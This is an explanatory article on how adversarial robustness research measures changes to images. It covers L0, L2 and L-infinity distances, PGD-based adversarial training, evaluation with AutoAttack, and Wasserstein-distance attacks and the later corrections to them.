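# Perceptual distance measures in adversarial robustness and distributionally robust training

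## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what does training against the worst one mean?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model err, although a person would still give the input its original label. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Adversarial examples also exist for malware detectors and speech recognisers, but most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the change can be too faint to see.

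Anyone who wants to defend a classifier must first state which changes to an image it should withstand, usually by choosing a distance between images and a limit on that distance. Claims about the classifier's robustness then hold only relative to that choice.

### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. The running example here is CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier is a function with adjustable parameters $\theta$, nowadays a neural network, that turns these numbers into ten probabilities, one for each class. It predicts the class with the highest probability.

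A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly a network with parameters $\theta$ does on an image $x$ with correct label $y$. The common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is close to 0 when that probability is near 100% and about 2.3 when the probability is 10%. Ordinary training adjusts $\theta$ until the average loss over the data is small.

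The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). They searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a class of their choosing. With AlexNet, an early deep image network, they made photographs that looked like the originals but that the network all labelled as an ostrich. They also compared such changes with random noise on pictures of handwritten digits, and found that the direction of a change matters far more than its size. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy down to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable but about half of them still correctly labelled.

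Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph that the image network GoogLeNet classified as "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows whether to increase or decrease each number in the image to raise the loss, and changed every number by 0.007 in that direction. GoogLeNet then classified the altered image as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the photograph looked the same.

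A step of 0.007 is about the smallest an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) describes the panda perturbation as smaller than a standard file can store. People may therefore fail to notice such a change for reasons that have little to do with how they recognise animals. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) attributes this failure to limits in visual acuity and contrast sensitivity.

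Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a slight perturbation can change a network's output substantially because its effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average magnitude $m$. Moving each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by $\varepsilon m n$, so the shift grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than $\varepsilon$. With 3,072 inputs and an $\varepsilon$ of 8/255, the shift is roughly $96m$. Neural networks are not linear, but on this account they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

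### Imperceptible and label-preserving changes

The term "adversarial example" is used with two different requirements. One is that a person cannot tell the changed image from the original. The other is that a person must still give the image its original label, even if the change is visible. A cat photograph with a garish patch in the corner meets only the second requirement.

A change that people cannot see is different from a change that does not alter the label they would give the image, though researchers often write as if the two were the same. Goodfellow (2018), who says he coined the term "adversarial example", notes that the field has no standard definition of it and that the change need not be small or imperceptible. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) defines a "perceptual" threat model, which covers only changes that a person cannot see, and an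 "unrestricted" one, which covers any input on which the classifier and people disagree about the label. Testing them also takes different experiments, because people must see both images to judge whether a change is imperceptible but only the changed image to judge its label.

### The ideal perturbation set and its substitutes

For imperceptible changes, the right set is easy to write down. Let $d^*(x, x')$ be the true perceptual distance, meaning how different the images $x$ and $x'$ look to a person, and let $\varepsilon^*$ be the threshold below which people cannot tell them apart. Laidlaw and colleagues define the ideal set of changed versions of $x$ as

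$$\{\,x' : d^*(x, x') \le \varepsilon^*\,\},$$

and add that the threshold may vary from image to image.

Nobody can compute $d^*$. Its values exist only as human judgements, and an attack or a training run needs the distance again and again, for many thousands of images. Every practical method therefore substitutes a distance $d$ that a computer can evaluate and a fixed radius $\varepsilon$. The perturbation set, which many papers call the threat model, becomes

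$$\{\,x' \in [0,1]^n : d(x, x') \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

For CIFAR-10 the most common choice is the L-infinity distance, the largest change to any single colour value, with a radius of 8/255. Each value may then change by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. Other distances count the altered pixels, measure how much brightness must move across the image and how far, or compare activations inside a neural network. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) wrote that "no distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity" and left the search for a good one to others.

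*Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021) describes two ways a substitute can go wrong. The set can be too narrow and leave out changes that nobody would notice. A model that withstands everything inside the set may then still fail on an invisible change outside it. For instance, slightly bending the picture's contours can defeat a classifier trained under L-infinity. The set can also be too broad and include changes that alter what the image shows. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme case in which an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half of the brightness range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label correctly.

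A distance can rule out a harmless change and allow a destructive one at the same radius, so tuning $\varepsilon$ may only reduce one of these errors by increasing the other.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces each training image by the worst version of it in the perturbation set. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{x' :\, d(x,x') \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x', y) \Big].$$

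Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of images and labels, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the allowed change that raises the current model's loss the most. The trainer then chooses parameters that keep the average of this worst-case loss as low as possible, which is the outer minimum. Without the inner maximum, the formula describes ordinary training.

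The label $y$ stays the same throughout. Goodfellow and colleagues described this as replacing the human labeller with a rule that copies labels from nearby points. The rule is sound only if the set contains no image that a person would label differently. If the set is too broad, the model is trained on wrong labels, and maximizing the loss will tend to select the mislabelled images because they tend to raise it most.

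Training has to use the worst change because random ones do very little to make the model robust. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. Their one-step attack caused an error rate of 89.4% on a network with ordinary training and 17.9% on a network trained against the attack. Networks trained on random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the attacked images, depending on the kind of noise.

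For a neural network nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and take a small step uphill.
2. If the step has left the perturbation set, project back, that is, move to the nearest image inside it.
3. Repeat from the new image.

Under L-infinity both operations are simple. The step moves each number by a fixed amount $\alpha$ up or down, according to the sign of the gradient, and the projection cuts each number back to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value:

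$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection. On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and a radius of 8, counted on the scale from 0 to 255. A colour value of 100 could thus end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Seven steps in one direction would carry it to 114, and the projection stops it at 108.

Training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of images, the algorithm runs PGD against the current network, computes the loss on the changed images, and updates $\theta$ to lower it. Danskin's theorem shows that under smoothness conditions this update reduces the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not meet these conditions exactly, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the loss on attacked images still kept falling in these experiments.

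### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and why attacks give only an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is, strictly, the share of test images for which the model correctly classifies every image in that image's perturbation set. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at the usual radius of 8/255.

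Each image has 3,072 numbers to vary, so no one can check every perturbed version in the allowed set. Researchers instead run attacks and count the test images that the model still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that the model fails on that image, but a better attack might succeed where another failed, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

Stronger attacks lowered the upper bound on worst-case accuracy for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. The same network scored 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training.

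Many defences have looked more robust than they were because they were tested with weak attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced part of this problem to numerical rounding. When a network gives its answer a probability close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, and the network looks robust because the attack has stopped making progress.

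AutoAttack combines four attacks that need no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. The third looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between classes, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 79.67% under the cross-entropy version of PGD alone and 40.22% under all four attacks.

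Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. In 13 cases the drop was more than 10 percentage points. Robust accuracy fell only from 47.04% to 44.04% for a model from Mądry's group, but from 64.25% to zero for one defence for handwritten digits. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust models, now uses AutoAttack for scoring, but the resulting figures are still upper bounds on robust accuracy.

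A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no allowed change can succeed, which is much harder to get than an upper bound. Together, the two bounds can give a narrow range for the true value. For one handwritten-digit model in the same evaluation, a proof guaranteed at least 93.32% accuracy under attack, and AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 93.96%. Both figures apply only to changes within the chosen radius, under the chosen distance measure.

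### Adversarial training as distributionally robust optimization

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) means choosing the parameters that minimize the expected loss on the worst distribution in a given family:

$$\min_\theta \max_{P \in \mathcal{Q}} C_P(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{Q}$ is the family and $C_P(\theta)$ is the expected loss when examples come from the distribution $P$. To get adversarial training, take every rule that moves each image to some other image within the radius, and let $\mathcal{Q}$ contain the distribution of images that each rule produces. The worst rule is the one that makes the worst allowed change to each image separately, so the maximum over distributions equals the average of the maxima in the formula of Mądry and colleagues.

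In group DRO, the variant common in work on fairness, the family is a short list of subpopulations chosen in advance. In adversarial training the family is usually infinite, and the distance and radius alone determine what belongs to it. Słowik and Bottou conclude that DRO moves the problem of adversarial examples into the choice of family rather than solving it, and that using DRO for adversarial robustness without a reliable perceptual distance "might be fundamentally flawed".

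## How do L0, L2 and L-infinity measure a change to an image?

Researchers most often define a perturbation set with the L0, L2 or L-infinity distance. Computing any of these means subtracting the original image from the changed one, value by value, and reducing the differences to a single number. The result does not depend on where a pixel is or what the image shows.

### Definitions

Let $\delta = x' - x$ be the list of changes, with one entry $\delta_i$ for each of the image's $n$ values. For any $p \ge 1$, the $L_p$ distance is

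$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^n |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 2$ this is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the square root of the summed squares:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2}.$$

As $p$ grows, the largest entry dominates the sum more and more. In the limit only that entry matters, which gives the L-infinity distance:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

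The L0 distance counts the entries that differ from zero:

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \#\{\,i : \delta_i \neq 0\,\}.$$

Strictly speaking, L0 is not a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count the same. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count pixels rather than colour values, so a pixel counts once if any of its three values changes.

Under an L0 limit of ten, an attacker may change up to ten pixels to any colour but must leave the rest unchanged. Under an L-infinity limit, the attacker may change every value in the image, but none by more than the limit. An L2 limit caps the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones. Squaring gives large changes more weight. A single change of 0.5 adds as much to the sum as a hundred changes of 0.05, although the hundred small changes total ten times as much before squaring.

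The L1 distance ($p = 1$) adds up the sizes of the changes. Attacks under an L1 limit tend to make large changes to a few values. In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested whether they have to. Their L1 limit of 4 for CIFAR-10 would let an attacker push four colour values from one extreme to the other, so they also capped the change to any single value and made three existing attacks search within both limits. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained network, caps of 32/255 or lower preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success, while the median largest change fell by 80%. For one attack on a CIFAR-10 network, a cap of 8/255 lowered the success rate only from 96.91% to 93.02%, even though using the full L1 limit then meant changing at least 128 values. Results for adversarially trained networks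 were more mixed.

### Where each distance came from

Szegedy and colleagues used L2 in their search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen class, and gave no argument for L2 when they set up the problem. In Carlini and Wagner's description, the method minimizes

$$c\,\|x' - x\|_2^2 + \mathrm{loss}_t(x'),$$

where the second term is small when the network assigns the image to the target class $t$. It then repeats the search with different values of $c$ to find the smallest change that still works. Squared L2 distance is convenient here because it is smooth everywhere, so a gradient method can reduce both terms together.

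Szegedy and colleagues reported their changes as a root-mean-square, which is the L2 distance divided by $\sqrt{n}$. This measures the typical change per value, so unlike the L2 distance, it can be compared across images of different sizes.

Goodfellow and colleagues based their case for L-infinity on the precision of cameras and image files. Digital images often use 8 bits per value and so discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier has no good reason to respond to a change if every part of it is too small for the sensor or the file to record. This supports an L-infinity limit, which caps the largest change to any single value, however many values change. The argument is not about human eyesight, and it covers only changes below the precision of the equipment.

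Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, instead tried to change as few input features as possible. They expected this to help attackers most with inputs such as malware programs, which are harder to modify than images. Their attack computes how each pixel affects the network's output for each class. It then finds the two pixels that, if brightened, would best raise the target class's output and lower the others, sets both to full brightness, and repeats. On MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, the attack reached the target class in 97.10% of attempts, and successful attacks changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels.

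Carlini and Wagner built one attack for each of the three distances to defeat defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first. This defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but all three new attacks succeeded on every image tested. Carlini and Wagner used all three distances because most earlier work had chosen one of them and the defence's developers had claimed security under two. They considered none of the three perfect and did not say which was best.

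In one of their results, they made the network Inception v3 misclassify images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each value. The L-infinity distance is then a single brightness step, the smallest change a file can record.

### One white pixel and faint noise

Take a CIFAR-10 photograph with values from 0 to 1, and change it in two different ways. First, move all 3,072 values by 8/255, some up and some down, so that the whole image carries faint noise. (This assumes that no value is so close to 0 or 1 that it cannot move the full amount.) Second, leave the photograph alone except for one black pixel, and turn that pixel white. The L2 distances are

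$$\sqrt{3072} \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 1.74 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.73.$$

| Distance from the original | Faint noise everywhere | One pixel from black to white |
|---|---|---|
| L0, in pixels | 1,024 | 1 |
| L1 | 96.4 | 3 |
| L2 | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| L-infinity | 0.031 | 1 |

One change looks like slight graininess across the picture and the other like a bright dot on a dark area, but they are almost the same size under L2. The noise is 1,024 times as large as the dot under L0, while the dot is about 32 times as large as the noise under L-infinity. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 therefore allows only the noise, an L0 limit of one pixel allows only the dot, and an L2 limit of 1.74 allows both.

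The four distances in the table do not depend on whether each value goes up or down, so they are the same for the random noise, a brighter photograph and an adversarial pattern. Raising all 3,072 values by 8/255 makes the photograph slightly brighter, with no grain. Moving each value by 8/255 in the direction that raises a network's loss may produce an adversarial example. Later work produced many cases in which such distances do not match human judgement.

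### Cheap steps and cheap projections

These distances became standard largely because they are convenient. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) notes that a computer can evaluate an $L_p$ distance quickly. The paper also tests putting people into the search by asking a participant to pick the candidate images that look closest to the original, which took around ten questions per adversarial example. Adversarial training is much larger in scale, since taking seven attack steps on each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images requires 350,000 steps per pass through the data.

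Each round of projected gradient descent consists of an uphill step and a projection. L2 and L-infinity have a simple formula for each operation. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For a small change, the loss rises by about

$$g \cdot \delta = g_1\delta_1 + \dots + g_n\delta_n.$$

Under an L-infinity limit, the attacker can choose each $\delta_i$ separately, and the best choice moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. Under an L2 limit, the total length of the change is fixed, and the best choice points it straight along the gradient:

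$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g) \quad (L_\infty), \qquad\qquad \delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2} \quad (L_2).$$

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) reports that the L-infinity step takes one call to back-propagation, the routine that computes gradients in ordinary training. The L2 step needs only one more division. For a gradient of $(3, -4)$ and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the L-infinity step is $(0.1, -0.1)$ and the L2 step is $(0.06, -0.08)$.

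Projection is just as cheap. Under L-infinity it cuts each change back to the limit separately, and under L2 it shrinks the whole change by one factor:

$$\delta_i \leftarrow \min(\max(\delta_i, -\varepsilon), \varepsilon) \quad (L_\infty), \qquad \delta \leftarrow \delta \cdot \min\!\Big(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\Big) \quad (L_2).$$

Suppose several steps have produced the change $(0.12, -0.09)$, whose L2 length is 0.15. With a limit of 0.1, the L-infinity projection returns $(0.10, -0.09)$ and the L2 projection returns $(0.08, -0.06)$. The attack then clips any image value outside the range from 0 to 1, which can only bring the image closer to the original.

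This scheme suits L0 less well because the gradient predicts the loss accurately only for small changes, and an L0 attack may turn a pixel from black to white. This is one reason to search step by step, as Papernot and colleagues did, recomputing each pixel's effect after every pair of changes.

For distances outside the $L_p$ family, attacks have mostly relied on penalty methods, which minimize the sum of the loss and a weighted distance. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* that this is slow because the best weight can differ by orders of magnitude between images and models, so the attack has to search for it. Their method adjusts the weight during the attack. It handled L1, L2, a colour-difference formula and a distance computed by a neural network, using a similar or smaller amount of computation than the specialised attacks they compared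 it with. The computational advantage of the $L_p$ distances is therefore smaller than it once was, at least for attacks.

The same formulas help with proofs of robustness. Consider a linear classifier that computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ and decides between two classes by its sign. No change within the limit can move the score by more than

$$\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1 \quad (L_\infty) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \varepsilon\,\|w\|_2 \quad (L_2).$$

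If the score is further from zero than that, the prediction cannot change. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that for logistic regression, a classifier of this kind, their one-step attack is the exact worst case.

Deep networks need more work, but an L-infinity limit is convenient because it confines each input value to a known interval. From these, one can compute an interval for every number in the first layer, then the second, and so on to the output. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the calculation proves that the network classifies the image correctly under every allowed change. The intervals tend to widen from layer to layer, so the proof can fail even when no allowed change would cause an error. Salamati and colleagues observe that most work on training with such guarantees uses L1 or L-infinity.

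Using the same distance and radius also lets researchers compare results, because defences are then tested against the same set of allowed changes. Researchers can check whether an attack stayed within an L-infinity limit by finding the largest change it made to any pixel value.

### The standard radii and human vision

For L-infinity, the usual radii are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. For L2 on CIFAR-10 it is 0.5. RobustBench uses all three.

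The two CIFAR-10 radii allow quite different changes. An L2 radius of 0.5 lets an attacker change one colour value by half the brightness range, about 16 times the L-infinity limit. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 3,072 values, each can move by only about 2.3/255. The faint noise in the example above has an L2 distance of 1.74, so it is well outside the L2 limit although it is within the L-infinity one.

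An L2 radius also depends on image size. Networks for ImageNet commonly take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, seven times the width and height of a CIFAR-10 picture. Changing every value by the same amount therefore produces an L2 distance seven times as large. For a 224 by 224 picture, a change of 4/255 to every value gives an L2 distance of about 6.1.

The most widely used radius, 8/255, comes from Mądry and colleagues. They wrote that the perturbation set should capture perceptual similarity, adopted the L-infinity ball from Goodfellow and colleagues as a natural choice, and left fuller measures of similarity to future research. They cited no measurements of human vision to support their radii of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST. The argument from 8-bit precision doesn't justify either radius, because it applies only to changes smaller than one brightness step.

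Goodfellow and colleagues had already gone well beyond that precision, with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 on MNIST, or about 64 brightness steps. They argued instead that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, so a classifier should cope with a moderate shift, and that people can read the altered digits without difficulty. These are reasons to think that the label is still correct, but they don't show that the change is invisible.

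Practical limits on training may also matter. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes retraining the MNIST network with radii from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. Training worked up to 0.3, the standard MNIST radius, but failed at every larger radius, where the paper calls the distortion "clearly perceptible".

Papernot and colleagues tested their L0 changes on 349 people recruited online. Participants saw original or altered digits and answered whether each was a digit and, if so, which one. They named 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly. When up to 112 of the 784 pixels (14.29%) were changed, they named about 90% correctly, and above that level the figure dropped to 71%. The paper concludes that people cannot perceive the changes, but the study tested only whether participants could read the digits, not whether they noticed the changes.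 Dozens of pixels at full brightness on a black background are easy to see.

CIEDE2000, a colour-science formula for the difference between two colours, has a closer link to visibility. Manufacturers use it to check displays and printed materials. According to Rony and colleagues, a difference below 1 is usually read as imperceptible, one between 1 and 2 as visible on close inspection, and one between 2 and 10 as visible at a glance. These thresholds apply to a pair of colours, but attacks accumulate the differences over all pixels in an image, and the total has no known threshold of visibility.

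## How do Wasserstein distance and SSIM measure a change to an image?

The $L_p$ distances compare two images only position by position, so moving an object by one pixel can count as much as replacing it with a different object. The image Wasserstein distance avoids this by measuring how much brightness must move, and how far, to turn one image into the other. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of the two images in small windows.

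### Image Wasserstein distance

The image Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, treats each pixel's brightness as a pile of mass and measures the least work needed to rearrange one image's piles into the other's. Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) report in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* that image researchers proposed it as a closer match to perception as early as 1989. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) used it to define a perturbation set in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*.

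The definition requires both images to have the same total mass, so Wong and colleagues first divide each image by its own total. The mass of each image then adds up to 1. A transport plan $\Pi$ is a table in which the entry $\Pi_{ij}$ states how much mass moves from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$. The ground cost $C_{ij}$ is the price of moving one unit of mass between those two pixels. The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

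$$d_W(x, x') = \min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\, C_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \quad \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = x'_j.$$

The two conditions mean that the plan takes from each pixel exactly its mass in the original image and delivers to each pixel exactly its mass in the changed image.

Wong and colleagues set the ground cost to the straight-line distance between pixels, which is 1 for side-by-side pixels and about 1.41 for diagonal neighbours. In colour images, mass can move only within its own colour channel. Separately, the same formula can measure the distance between two distributions of examples, with probability in place of brightness.

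Suppose a row of three pixels has all its mass in the first, $(1, 0, 0)$. The Wasserstein distance is 1 if the mass moves to the second pixel and 2 if it moves to the third. In both cases the L2 distance is 1.41 and the L-infinity distance is 1, because neither depends on how far apart the pixels are.

### Projected Sinkhorn iterations

Wong and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) to attack a classifier within a Wasserstein radius. PGD's projection step is a one-line formula under L2 and L-infinity. But under the Wasserstein distance, even measuring the distance between two images requires solving an optimization problem with one unknown for every pair of pixels, one from each image. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 1,024 pixels, so there are 1,048,576 unknowns per colour channel.

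The projection must find a new image as well as a plan. If $w$ is the image after the uphill step, the task is to find the image $z$ that solves

$$\min_{z,\,\Pi \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\|w - z\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \quad \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = z_j, \quad \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij} \le \varepsilon.$$

General-purpose solvers can do this, but far too slowly to run at every step of an attack. Wong and colleagues made the problem easier by adding an entropy term, $\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\log \Pi_{ij}$, to the quantity being minimized. This term favours plans that spread mass over many pixels, and it forces the best plan into a simple form:

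$$\Pi_{ij} = a_i \, e^{-\psi C_{ij} - 1} \, b_j.$$

The algorithm now needs only one factor $a_i$ per row of the table, one factor $b_j$ per column, and a single number $\psi$, which works as a price on distance. Projected Sinkhorn iteration adjusts them in turn:

1. Rescale each row so that it adds up to the mass of that pixel in the original image.
2. Rescale each column to match the candidate image $z$, which changes along with the column factors.
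3. Compare the cost of the plan with $\varepsilon$. If it is too high, raise $\psi$ to discourage long moves. If there is room to spare, lower it.

To save more time, Wong and colleagues let mass move only within a 5 by 5 square around its starting pixel, which leaves 25 possible destinations instead of 1,024. On CIFAR-10, the procedure typically converged after 30 to 40 iterations, each taking about 0.02 seconds for a batch of 100 images.

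With the entropy term, the result is no longer the allowed image nearest to $w$, but it is always in the allowed set because the plan still meets the cost limit.

### The 2019 results

Wong and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with 94.7% clean accuracy. At a Wasserstein radius of 0.01, the attack fooled the network on 25% of the images. At a radius of 0.1, which is enough to move 10% of an image's mass by one pixel, the network's accuracy fell to 3%.

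They then trained a network against the attack. It was 80.7% accurate on clean images and 76% accurate under attack at a radius of 0.1. A third network, trained for provable robustness to L-infinity changes of up to 2/255, was only 66% accurate on clean images but still 61% accurate under attack at the same Wasserstein radius. This suggested that robustness under one distance could carry over to the other.

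None of these figures comes with a proof. Many proof methods start from an interval of possible values for each pixel, as described above for L-infinity, but Wong and colleagues showed that such intervals are useless for Wasserstein distance. Moving all of one pixel's mass to its neighbours adds very little distance, so any single pixel can reach its lowest or highest value and the intervals rule nothing out. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) mention in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* that Levine and Feizi have since developed a certification method for this perturbation set.

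### The 2020 corrections

Wu and colleagues tested the accuracy of the approximate projection on two random lists of 400 numbers, each with a total mass of 1, that were 0.797 apart. They projected the second list onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the first. An exact projection would be on the boundary, at a distance of 0.5, but projected Sinkhorn gave distances of 0.267, 0.402 or 0.437, depending on the weight of the entropy term. With a radius of 1.0, the second list was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but the algorithm moved it closer to the first, to a distance between 0.356 and 0.555. Reducing the entropy term further led to numerical errors.

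In an attack, this error undoes much of each uphill step's progress. Wu and colleagues found that with small steps the attack hardly lowered accuracy, because every projection moved the image back towards the original.

One attack searches over transport plans instead of images. For a fixed penalty on distance, it can compute the best plan exactly and separately for each pixel. It finds the right penalty by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, usually in 15 rounds. A second attack uses the Frank–Wolfe method, which replaces the projection with a simpler linear problem at each step.

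The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.005, a twentieth of the radius in the 2019 headline result. The last column shows the lower of the scores under the two new attacks.

| Network | Projected Sinkhorn, 2019 setting | Projected Sinkhorn, best working setting | Attacks by Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.7% | 65.6% | 3.4% |
| Trained by Wong and colleagues | 81.5% | 81.0% | 41.2% |
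| Trained by Wu and colleagues | 81.8% | 80.1% | 56.8% |

Wong and colleagues reported 76% accuracy at a radius of 0.1 because their attack was weak. A stronger attack reduced their network's accuracy to 41.2% at a much smaller radius. On MNIST, training against projected Sinkhorn made the network less robust to the exact attack. At a radius of 0.1, its accuracy was 1.1%, compared with 63.4% for an ordinary network. Wu and colleagues suggest that the trained network had overfitted to the one attack used in training.

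Hu and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They kept the Sinkhorn approach but took larger steps and followed the gradient itself, whereas the 2019 attack used only its sign. Their attack reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network trained by Wong and colleagues from 82% to 20% at a setting that corresponds to a radius of about 0.1. (They report radii multiplied by the number of pixels, and this conversion assumes 1,024 pixels.) A network they trained against their own attack kept about 52% accuracy at that setting.

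The two new attacks came out independently. appliedAI, a German AI organisation, later compared them on ten ImageNet classes with their default parameters. The Frank–Wolfe attack fooled the network far more often but took 902 seconds per batch on average, compared with 329 for the attack by Hu and colleagues.

### Brightness and the limits of the pixel range

Hu and colleagues also found two mistakes in the 2019 definition. One is that it divides each image by its total mass, which removes information about the image's overall brightness, so the distance between an image and a dimmed copy of it is 0. When they divided every pixel value in the MNIST test images by 30, the supposedly robust network misclassified 86% of them.

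They therefore required the changed image to have the same total mass as the original. This closes the loophole but also excludes every change in overall brightness. Raising every pixel value in a photograph by 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, which nobody would notice, puts the image outside the perturbation set at any radius.

The other mistake is clipping pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping is harmless under an $L_p$ distance, but under the Wasserstein distance it destroys mass and may push the image out of the ball. This rarely happened with the 2019 attack because it often used less than half of the allowed distance. Hu and colleagues found that, after clipping, images from a stronger attack exceeded the limit by 50% on average and sometimes by more than 200%.

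Both 2020 papers correct for this. Before the correction, one MNIST batch attacked by Wu and colleagues contained a pixel value of 4.1, where white is 1. Forcing all values into range raised the measured accuracy of the ordinary MNIST network at a radius of 0.1 from 42.6% to the 63.4% given above. The figures in the table include this correction for the new attacks but not for projected Sinkhorn, so the true gap between the attacks may be wider.

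### Shifting an image by one pixel

Take a picture with a black margin, so that no mass leaves the frame, and shift the whole picture one pixel to the right. Moving every unit of mass by one pixel costs

$$1 \times 1 = 1.$$

The shift moves the average position of the mass by exactly one pixel, so no transport plan can move the mass less than one pixel on average. The Wasserstein distance is therefore 1 whatever the picture shows, and a shift of two pixels gives a distance of 2.

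This is a sensible way to rank shifts, and measurements on real images agree with it fairly well. Hu and colleagues shifted CIFAR-10 photographs by 5%, 10% and 20% of their width and found average Wasserstein distances of 1.0, 2.0 and 3.7. The L2 distance only doubled over the same range, from 41.0 to 82.6 on their scale.

But a Wasserstein distance of 1 is ten times the radius of 0.1 that Wong and colleagues highlighted, and 200 times the radius of 0.005 at which Wu and colleagues reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 3.4%. A radius of 0.1 allows a shift of at most a tenth of a pixel, which moves 10% of each pixel's mass to its right-hand neighbour.

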